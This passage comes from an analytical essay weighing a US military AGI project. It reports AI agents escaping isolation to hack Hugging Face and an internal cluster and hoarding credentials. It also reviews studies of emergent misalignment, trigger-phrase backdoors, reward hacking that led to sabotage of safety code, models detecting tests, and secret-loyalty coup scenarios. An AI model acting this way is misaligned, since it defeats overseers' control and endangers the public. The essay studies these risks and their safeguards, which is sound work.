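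Isolation is a clearer advantage. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that a government project train its models in data centres with no outside connection. OpenAI's agents got out through an internal service that had internet access for a limited purpose, so complete isolation would probably have kept them away from Hugging Face. They also took over a research cluster inside OpenAI, which isolation would not have prevented. The military would have to give up some of that isolation to use the model in the field.

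A government could also order all the American developers to stop at once. Hastings-Woodhouse considers this a key advantage of a single project, which could set one threshold for pausing without the risk that a less careful American company would overtake it. She notes that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards in that situation.

Having one developer instead of several also leaves fewer chances for something to go wrong. Suppose three companies each have a 5 percent chance of losing control of their AI, and their failures are independent. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent, so a merged project would be safer if its own risk were below that. But the companies train their models in similar ways, and a weakness in one company's methods probably exists in the others' too. If all three would fail together or not at all, the merged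 project would be safer only if its risk were below 5 percent.

Supporters can cite the nuclear navy as evidence that military discipline works with dangerous technology. Military writers also saw this danger early. Eshelman and Derrick (2015) warned in *Relying on the Kindness of Machines?*, published in the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, that software agents with goals could become adversaries. They cited the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who argued that such agents will try to acquire resources and break into other machines because this helps with almost any goal. Some of the agents of July 2026 behaved much as he predicted, collecting for the group passwords and access that were no use for their own tasks.

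Eshelman and Derrick also noted that US Cyber Command, which defends the military's networks, was preparing for human hackers rather than artificial agents. They asked the Pentagon to set up a working group on the subject. Ten years later, Congress ordered a committee on advanced AI, but by the following June there was no public sign that it had met. A military with the authority and discipline to deal with a danger can still fail to treat it as urgent.

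### What it might do worse

The main worry is haste, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum analyze using a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer's safety range is the highest level of capability it can handle safely, and its capability frontier is the level it has reached. The developer is safe as long as the frontier stays below the safety range. Suppose the frontier starts at level 6 and rises by two levels a month, while the safety range starts at 10 and rises by one. They meet after four months, at level 14. A rich project that doubled both speeds would reach level 14 in two months and be no safer. To stay in control, it would have to speed up safety research more than capability research, or stop.

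In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, called the congressional commission's proposal a "suicide race" that would leave no opportunity to solve the problem of control. He claimed that the leading experts agree nobody can control a system better than humans at general reasoning. That overstates the agreement. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned, power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Tegmark is right that a race leaves less time to solve the problem, but he doesn't show that developers would run out of time.

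Secrecy would also reduce outside review, though private AI projects already get little of it. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This excluded the warnings in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own cluster. A classified project might publish nothing. The Pentagon's inspector general could investigate it and report to Congress, but Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that the office has the technical expertise to judge how well a project was managing AI risks.

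Secrecy also affects outsiders, and it would make the same technical failure more dangerous if a military owned the AI. Hugging Face could publicise the break-in and learn within days who was responsible, but a victim of a secret military AI might never find out, or might blame the wrong country. If the escaped agents had belonged to the Pentagon and the victim had been a Chinese company, Beijing could easily have taken the break-in for a deliberate American attack.

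A project might also struggle to keep the people who find such failures. Specialists in the catastrophic risks of AI are scarce, and Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in that field. Security clearance would exclude many foreign researchers, and others would refuse to work for the military. The government has also been careless with the specialists it had. According to Rendall and colleagues, the Trump administration's attempt to dismiss recently hired federal staff in early 2025 meant dismissing most federal employees who worked on AI, including AI safety. A project with a large budget and a sense of national emergency could hire quickly, as Los Alamos did, but it would more easily attract people who believe in the race than people who doubt it.

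Commanders would then want to use the result. In his January 2026 memo, Hegseth had already ranked the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of imperfect alignment. A military project would also aim to build AI that is good at breaking into computers, an ability that OpenAI treated as a danger to measure before release.

### A project that could abandon the race

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a government AGI project less dangerous if one happens, without arguing for or against it. She draws on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance. Most of her seven safety features are ways to notice danger early and stop.

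Technical staff would report to the leadership regularly, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list. Urgent warnings would travel through a system like CRITIC, which the US government set up in 1959 to bring critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who thought a decision unsafe could also challenge it before a panel of experts, through a representative who would keep their names secret.

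Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, though a long pause would need approval from more senior people. The official who carried out the halt would have no contact with the model, in case it could talk them out of it. Development would also stop automatically at fixed points, such as before training, before internal use and before the model received new permissions. To continue, the team would need a supermajority of a civilian board to accept its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step was safe. Congress would give the board legal power to refuse, which the physicists who advised the government on using the atomic bomb in 1945 did not have.

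These rules would probably have helped at OpenAI. The team that noticed the agents' behaviour in May could have halted the training run, and Hastings-Woodhouse gives an attempt to leave a test environment as one example of a reason to do so. But a company could adopt nearly all of these rules. The main exception is the single threshold for pausing, and even that doesn't strictly require a merger, since a law could impose one threshold on every American developer.

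The most unusual part of the proposal is that the project should stop trying to build AGI if its leaders find compelling evidence that they cannot do so quickly and safely. The United States would then tell China that it had paused, share evidence of the danger that China could verify, and seek a treaty to limit the technology. To keep this option realistic, a separate office would estimate China's progress, so that the people building the AI could not exaggerate the threat to justify going faster. Another team would work on ways to verify a treaty.

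A short calculation shows what the option is worth. Let *a* be the chance that the project gets clear warning before it loses control, and *b* the chance that its leaders stop when they get one. If stopping in time removes the danger, the probability of losing control falls from *p* to

*p*(1 − *ab*).

If *p* is 20 percent and there is an even chance of warning, leaders who stop nine times in ten when warned cut the risk to 11 percent, while those who stop two times in ten cut it only to 18 percent. Even leaders who always stop when warned cannot get it below 10 percent, because half the time they have no warning. The calculation leaves out the risk that another country carries on and loses control of its own AI.

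The features mostly raise *a*, but the value of *b* depends on politics. The board would judge only technical safety, and elected leaders would decide what to do about China during a pause. General Groves kept the Manhattan Project going in 1944 despite fairly good evidence that Germany had no bomb. A president who had presented AGI as a matter of national survival would find it hard to announce that the project had stopped. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying the board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons facilities. Its five members need Senate confirmation, and no more than three can come from one party. That would make it harder, but not impossible, for a president to fill the board with people who always vote to continue.

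Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for a model much more advanced than today's. She concludes that pauses would probably be necessary and that following her rules would in effect delay AGI. She also wants a firm limit on how much AI may speed up the project's research, because research that runs 30 times faster might need at least 30 times as many hours of human review. Yet the military case for being first depends largely on such a speed-up. Following the proposal would therefore greatly strengthen premise 3 but greatly weaken premise 5, that the project makes an American victory more likely.

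### Is alignment a job for a Manhattan Project?

The philosophers Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung make a more basic objection in *Against the Manhattan Project Framing of AI Alignment* (2025). They criticize a way of talking about alignment, not a plan for a military laboratory. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum credit them with observing that AI companies in particular promote solving the alignment problem first and then building only aligned systems as a simple answer to the danger. This answer makes alignment sound like building the atomic bomb, a hard technical problem that enough scientists with enough money will eventually solve.

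Friederich and Dung question five assumptions behind this picture:

- An AI is either aligned or not.
- "Alignment" names one real phenomenon, as "fission" does.
- The problem is mainly scientific and technical.
- Researchers can realistically solve it.
- They can define clearly what would count as a solution.

The physicists at the first nuclear test in July 1945 knew within seconds that they had succeeded, but no comparable test exists for an aligned AI. Rendall and colleagues report that frontier models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour. Even an obedient AI may endanger everyone except its owner, a political problem with no parallel in physics. Friederich and Dung worry that the Manhattan Project comparison encourages people to develop and deploy AI irresponsibly fast, because it suggests that funding will produce a solution in time.

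A supporter of a military project has several answers. If alignment comes in degrees, more money and better researchers can improve it even if nobody ever solves it completely. The project may also not need a general solution. Rickover kept a particular set of reactors safe with particular crews, without solving nuclear safety in general, and a project could try to do the same with a few AI systems in isolated buildings. The Manhattan Project pursued several ways of producing bomb material at once because its leaders didn't know which would work, and Hastings-Woodhouse similarly recommends a separate team for each promising approach to alignment. Finally, a government is better placed than a company to deal with the political part of the problem, since it can pass laws and negotiate with other states.

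These are good reasons to spend public money on alignment research, but they don't justify a deadline. Groves could plan factories around a date because he could measure how much uranium and plutonium they produced. The director of an AI project could report how many tests a model had passed, but not how many more it needed to pass before it was safe to trust with something dangerous. The reply about reactors also depends on the AI staying within known limits. A project racing to superintelligence would be trying to make its AI more capable each year, which doesn't happen with a reactor.

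### Does military training damage the AI?

The builder's purpose might also change the AI itself. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, whereas the original model never did. These answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, as well as dangerous advice. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had chosen beforehand, the rate was about 6 percent.

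The comparison groups matter most for a military project. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The insecure code alone therefore didn't cause the misalignment, and the model seems to have learned something from the assistant's deception of the user. In another version, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to prompts with the phrase and seemed normal otherwise, so a tester who didn't know the phrase could have missed the problem.

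Later experiments found the effect elsewhere and suggested ways to reduce it:

| Study | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* | Bad medical, financial or sports advice | Up to 40% misaligned answers, even in some small models |
| Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* | Incorrect advice and insecure code | A "toxic persona" pattern inside the model predicts the effect, and a few hundred good examples largely reverse it |
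| MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* | Real programming tasks on which the model could cheat | The model tried to sabotage safety research code in 12% of tests |
| Betley and colleagues (2026), the version published in *Nature* | Insecure code, including newer models | Misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases |

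The Anthropic experiment is the closest to what happened in July 2026. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks where cheating earned a reward. Once it learned to cheat, it also began to deceive and sabotage, which nobody had trained it to do. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. OpenAI reports that cheating and unauthorised communication between agents both increased during a training run that contributed to its research model. This is consistent with the laboratory result but doesn't prove that the cause was the same.

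None of these experiments used military training, and they give little support to the simplest fear, that an AI trained to attack will turn on everyone. A military AI would learn to attack computers for users who had openly asked for this, under instructions that described the work as legitimate. That resembles the computer security class more than the deceived programmer. The fear is more plausible for training that involves deception, such as propaganda under false identities, or that rewards a model for reaching a target by breaking its own rules of engagement, which might teach it that rules are obstacles. Developers could check by giving one copy of a model ordinary training and another copy military training, then comparing their answers to the same unrelated questions.

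The known remedies are encouraging, but they work on misalignment that researchers created on purpose and knew how to find. A secret project would have fewer outsiders looking for unexpected kinds. Private developers also face the problem of misalignment, because any company that rewards its models for passing tests can teach them to cheat.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Even a model that isn't misaligned in this way could be dangerous in a crisis if it gave its commanders bad advice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues as evidence that language models have worrying tendencies towards nuclear escalation. In the experiment, described in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, each of five models ran eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly,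 even when the game began without a conflict. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 without the safety training that developers give to public models, which suggests that a military could make its models more dangerous by removing such training.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, tested newer models by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose what to announce and what to do, so it could bluff. Its options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation sometimes made an action more severe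 than the model intended, to imitate accidents.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent). No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. All-out nuclear war was rare. The number of games is small, but the result is unlikely to be chance. If the games were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from 76 to almost 100 percent. They aren't fully independent, because they involved only three models.

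Deadlines made a large difference. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games with no fixed end and lost all of them. When it knew a game would end on a certain turn, it escalated sharply and won three quarters of those games. A commander who had watched it only in the open-ended games would have badly misjudged it. Real crises often come with deadlines, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect military AI to shorten them further by speeding up decisions on both sides.

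The models knew that nobody would die, and the game rewarded them for winning, so the results don't show that a real military AI would start a nuclear war in 19 crises out of 20. Escalating to win is also a form of obedience, so the results are better evidence about what a commander should ask for than about whether the AI would escape control. The games had no human players for comparison, and human officers have also used nuclear weapons in war games. Several nuclear powers have promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every one would keep such a promise, and point to "Dead Hand", a Soviet system for partly automating retaliation.

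A human with the final say can still rely too heavily on an AI's advice. In earlier work that Rendall and colleagues cite, Payne argued that an AI programmed to treat both sides as rational actors might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that developers might instead train AI to be more reliable than people in a crisis. Before letting its own model advise anyone in a real crisis, a military could compare the model's reliability with that of its officers by giving both the same simulated crisis, with and without a deadline.

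## Who would command the AI, and what would stop its misuse?

If a military project kept its AI under control, the AI would do what its commanders wanted, so a great deal would depend on who they were and what could stop them. Premise 4 of the argument for a military project is that a hostile state would do worse things with such an AI than the United States would. American institutions give good reasons to believe this today. But these institutions work partly because officials need many people to carry out their orders, and an obedient AI would reduce that need.

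### The case for American command

An American president has to win an election, can be elected only twice, and needs Congress to pay for the armed forces. Judges can block presidential orders, and newspapers can publish secrets that embarrass the government. Members of the armed forces swear an oath to the Constitution and must obey lawful orders, but an order doesn't excuse an obvious crime. In 1971 a court martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering Vietnamese villagers at My Lai, although he said he had been following orders.

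China's leaders face much weaker limits. The People's Liberation Army answers to the Communist Party, and Chinese courts don't overrule the party's leaders. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. A military court sent him to prison, and other commanders carried out the order.

American protections have sometimes failed for years. After 2001 the NSA secretly collected records of millions of Americans' phone calls. The press, the courts and Congress acted as checks only after Edward Snowden, a contractor, copied files and exposed the programme in 2013. An appeals court found it unlawful in 2015, and Congress ended it the same year.

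### Why cooperation matters

Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove the need for these people. In August 1991, the men who tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev included the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB. Their coup collapsed within three days, partly because officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, an order that obedient machines would have followed.

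A simple formula shows how much protection large numbers give. If a plot needs *n* people, and each has an independent chance *q* of refusing and exposing it, the plot survives with probability

(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If *q* is 5 percent, a plot has a 0.6 percent chance of surviving if it needs 100 people, 60 percent if it needs ten, and 86 percent if it needs three. Real officers often wait to see what their colleagues do, so they protect a country less well than the formula implies. But a thousand copies of one AI model may protect the country no better than a single person, because they will probably all respond to the same order in the same way.

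### Three routes to a seizure of power

*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) discusses three routes to an AI-enabled coup: a military coup, a private group that builds its own armed force, and an elected leader who gradually dismantles the checks on his power.

A military coup could begin with an ordinary decision to replace pilots and soldiers with autonomous systems because rivals are doing so. The head of state could then insist that the systems put his commands first. The law may still forbid him to use them against Congress, but the systems could carry out his order without any human involvement. He might not need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the forces from intervening.

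A plotter without formal authority could use what Davidson and colleagues call a secret loyalty, in which someone at the developer trains a model to serve one person while it appears to serve everyone. The model then helps build its successor and passes the loyalty on, until a later version runs military systems. The experiments on emergent misalignment in the previous section make part of this plausible, since one model misbehaved only when it was given a trigger phrase. But nobody has shown that a hidden loyalty would survive several generations of training and testing.

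A private group would have to build its own force, which would require AI far better at designing weapons than anything available to the government, as well as factories, materials and enough time to work unnoticed. This route is mainly a concern with companies, because a military project already has an army.

The gradual route requires no weapons. An elected leader could use AI to watch opponents, tailor propaganda, find loopholes in constitutional safeguards and do the work of civil servants who would have objected. Each step might be legal or take years to reach a court. This route is the most serious of the three for premise 4, because elections, courts and newspapers could continue while losing their power to restrain the leader.

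Davidson and colleagues think the people most likely to attempt a coup using AI are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. A US military project would bring all of them into one chain of command. Their argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. It shows that such AI could make a coup possible, but not how likely one is. Successful military coups have been extremely rare in rich democracies, but that record may be a poor guide if AI can replace the soldiers that coups have needed until now.

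### What safeguards would help?

Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards for AI developers and governments to implement. The table lists the main ones, the dangers they address, and the difficulty of applying each one in a secret military project.

| Danger | Safeguard | Difficulty in a secret military project |
|---|---|---|
| AI that obeys only its leaders | Rules that make AI follow the law and refuse to help with a coup | The leaders could order a version without the rules |
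| Secret loyalties | Independent audits of the models, training data and code | Few outsiders would have clearance to look |
| Exclusive access to the best AI | Shared access for several institutions, and more oversight of the project | Officials could withhold access on security grounds |
| Dependence on one developer | Military AI from several independent suppliers | A merged project leaves only one supplier |

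Buying from several suppliers doesn't help against every kind of plot. Suppose three suppliers each have an independent 5 percent chance of delivering a model with a secret loyalty. If a plotter needs all three models, the chance of success is one in 8,000. If one compromised model is enough, buying from three suppliers is nearly three times as risky as buying from one. The armed forces would therefore have to divide their systems so that no single supplier's share would be enough for a coup against the rest.

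AI might also strengthen the check on commanders. A model that reliably refused unlawful orders could uphold the law better than many soldiers, because it would have no career or family that a commander could threaten. But somebody has to decide what counts as unlawful, and a commander who also controls the model's training can remove the refusals. Yudkowsky predicted in 2002 that a military project would treat a refusal as a fault to fix.

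### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over limits of this kind. Judge Rita Lin sets out the undisputed history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what officers asked Claude to do and had no way to alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. While the limits were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

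In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that lawmakers did not have AI surveillance in mind when they wrote the existing laws. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

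On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The second threat implied that the armed forces needed Claude, which conflicted with treating it as a danger to them.

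Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. He formalised the designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, who had written the memo justifying it, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said "I think we are very close here". The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that the armed forces also kept using Claude in their bombing campaign in Iran.

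Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Lin ruled on 27 August that officials had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism and denied it a chance to respond. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

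The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the legal test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had attacked Hegseth's decision, while her two colleagues doubted that a court could second-guess it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

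The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the Washington case defines a supply chain risk more broadly than the law in the other case does.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Main finding | Officials retaliated against Anthropic for its speech | The restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude could hinder military work |
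| The Pentagon's motive | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| The Pentagon's procedural errors | Harmful | Harmless |
| Effect | Blocks the wider ban on Anthropic | Lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own contracts |

Both rulings were still in force in late November. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases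 since 2018.

The dispute gives some support to premise 4. Anthropic defied the president in public, sued him and won in one of two courts. It then sold shares on the stock market at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. No Chinese developer could expect to do the same. But if Lin is right, the government also broke the Constitution to punish a critic who objected to domestic surveillance. Wanting to keep that option open doesn't show that the Pentagon planned mass surveillance. Still, Anthropic could refuse only because it was a private company that owned its model. In a military project, the officials who wanted to remove the limits would have owned the model.

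### Should a supplier set the limits?

The Pentagon argues that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces fight. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports a CNBC interview on 20 November in which Michael asked who is in the Pentagon's supply chain "besides weapons developers", and said that software those developers can't use is a risk to the supply chain. He described terms that ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. Those restrictions are broader than the two limits in Lin's account. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argues that Lin paid too little attention to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

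This is a serious argument. Unlike a president, Amodei can't be voted out of office. Another chief executive might refuse to help defend Taiwan because his company has customers in China. Michael also testified that Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the Pentagon call them in real time to ask for exceptions, but an officer under attack can't wait for a company's reply.

However, a supplier doesn't take command of the military by declining to sell it a service. Hegseth himself told Amodei that he had many other suppliers to choose from. Companies would be making defence policy only if every capable supplier imposed the same limit.

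"Elected government" also includes Congress, but the demand for "any lawful use" in every AI contract came from Hegseth's January memo. The law also leaves large gaps. For example, US agencies have bought Americans' location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI makes it much easier to turn such data into a detailed picture of a person's life. The Pentagon's argument is therefore strongest as a reason for Congress to write the limits into law. Until Congress does, much of the decision rests with the officials the limits would restrain.

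The Washington ruling also affects safeguards against coups. If a supplier's motives don't matter, the Pentagon could in principle exclude a company for training its model to refuse illegal orders. The company would have a good defence in an obvious case, since no contract authorises a coup. Its defence would be weaker if a president declared an insurrection and ordered drones to disperse a crowd, because the legality of that order might be unclear for months.

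### The rule on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons show how much depends on the word "lawful", because no American statute bans them. The main limit is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. It requires such weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

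The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human to approve each strike. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development starts and again before the armed forces use them. Some systems are exempt, including operator-supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, if there is an urgent military need. The directive is Pentagon policy, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress. A contract that allows all lawful uses therefore leaves most of the rules on autonomous weapons to the Pentagon.

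The definition has become harder to apply as AI has moved into planning. Noah Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need an update because people don't agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. If a model ranks targets and an officer approves one every 20 seconds, a human still selects each target. The weapon therefore doesn't fit the definition of an autonomous one, even though the officer may have no time to disagree with the ranking.

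In April 2026 the Pentagon quietly approved a new doctrine for choosing military targets. It describes a move from systems where humans initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine also warns that future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines without supplying them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. The official was describing current practice, while the doctrine's new chapter is about the future.

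In June Trump ordered the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A presidential memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, an Argentine version of the Bloomberg story.

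In October Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two months later an internal memo set deadlines for organising it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A single command could write consistent rules and train specialists. But Davidson and colleagues recommend that no one person direct enough autonomous forces to stage a coup. That limit would be harder to enforce if one command held most of those forces.

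### One project or several?

*Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) compares a single Western project, probably under heavy US government influence, with several competing ones. A single project would give spies fewer targets, but its effect on the race with China is unclear.

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a single AI project is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, but they are very uncertain about this. Forethought, the research organisation that published the work, calls it a rough research note. They would rather improve the design of either a single project or a multi-company arrangement than campaign for one of them. A single project with strong oversight might well be safer than several companies with no oversight.

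Private control concentrates power too. Voters don't choose the head of an AI company, and a board can find it hard to remove one. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within a week, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The employees had that power because the company still needed them, and a company that had replaced most of its researchers with AI could have ignored the threat.

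Rivals, customers and government regulators can constrain a company, which also has no army. A military project would have an army and no domestic rival, and it could use secrecy laws to keep critics away. But inspectors general, congressional committees and a president who must eventually leave office would oversee it. This comparison supports Aschenbrenner's view that an elected government is a safer owner than a company that has pulled far ahead. It doesn't support using a military project to replace several companies that still compete and that the government can still regulate.

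Competition, however, limits companies more than it limits the government. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, other suppliers accepted them. Having several developers can prevent any one chief executive from dictating to the armed forces, but the developers can restrain the armed forces only if most of them refuse together.

### Safer for whom?

Americans have the strongest reasons to accept premise 4, since they can vote, sue and protest. But they also have a particular reason for caution, because an abusive American government could use AI against them through its police, prisons and tax records, while a foreign government would have to defeat the United States first. Americans in groups that a future president might persecute therefore have less reason than Pentagon officials to assume that a US project is safer.

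American law protects foreigners far less than it protects Americans. The Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, generally doesn't cover foreigners abroad, and the NSA can collect their messages from American companies without an individual warrant. Anthropic's limits also protected only Americans from mass surveillance. The company went to court to defend that restriction, but its terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence.

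Most American allies would still probably prefer an American AI to a Chinese one. They share intelligence with Washington, and many rely on American troops. But documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that the NSA had targeted the phone of Germany's chancellor, Angela Merkel, and in January 2025 Trump refused to rule out using force to take Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO ally. Allies that already depend on American goodwill would depend on it much more if the United States could overrule every other state. Some might therefore want a share in running the project, an idea that Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) explores.

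Countries that trust neither power may want neither to win. During the Cold War, they could sometimes play one side against the other. When the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam in 1956, the Soviet Union helped instead. A decisive strategic advantage for either side would end this bargaining. People in countries at war with the United States have more immediate fears. In 2026 the Pentagon opened an investigation into a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children. NDTV did not report that AI chose the target. The children's families cannot vote in the US elections that are supposed to restrain the Pentagon.

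The value *v* of a rival's win, which determines how much risk a race is worth, therefore differs between countries. Someone who expects equally bad treatment from Washington and Beijing has a *v* of 1 and gains nothing from an American victory, but would still die in a disaster that the race made more likely.

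## Could a rival steal, sabotage or attack the project?

Premise 5, that a US project makes an American victory more likely, is true only if rivals can't copy the project's AI or stop the project before it finishes. China would have strong reasons to try both.

### Why a copy can erase a lead

A model's weights contain the results of everything its developer spent on chips, data and research. Google reportedly spent nearly $200 million to train Gemini Ultra, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the policy research organisation RAND. To use such a model, a thief who had stolen the weights would need only its general design, which the weights might reveal, and enough chips to run it. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent for about 750 words.

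Suppose a US project is eight months ahead of China, the lead CAISI measured in spring 2026, and Chinese spies copy its best model. China then has a model its own developers would have needed eight months to match. The project still has more chips, so it can run more copies, and it still knows how it built the model and can build a better one. But if the spies can repeat the theft every three months, China will never be more than three months behind the project's best model.

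Theft could also bring in new competitors. Harris and Harris (2025) point out in *America's Superintelligence Project* that Russia lacks the chips and researchers to train a frontier model but may have enough computing power to run a stolen one.

Some secrets are much smaller than a model's weights, so protecting the weights isn't enough. Frontier weights take up terabytes, which gives a developer some chance of noticing when someone copies them, but an engineer can carry a model's design in her head. Researchers at frontier developers told Harris and Harris that a single idea about algorithms could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. Such an idea could make up for having only a tenth of America's chips.

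### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff and sending in soldiers. Attackers have used the vast majority of these methods against real targets. RAND sorted attackers into five groups by their resources and defined a security level that would stop each group.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it takes, or who has reached it |
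|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Security tools that any technology company can get |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | Most frontier developers are completing this level |
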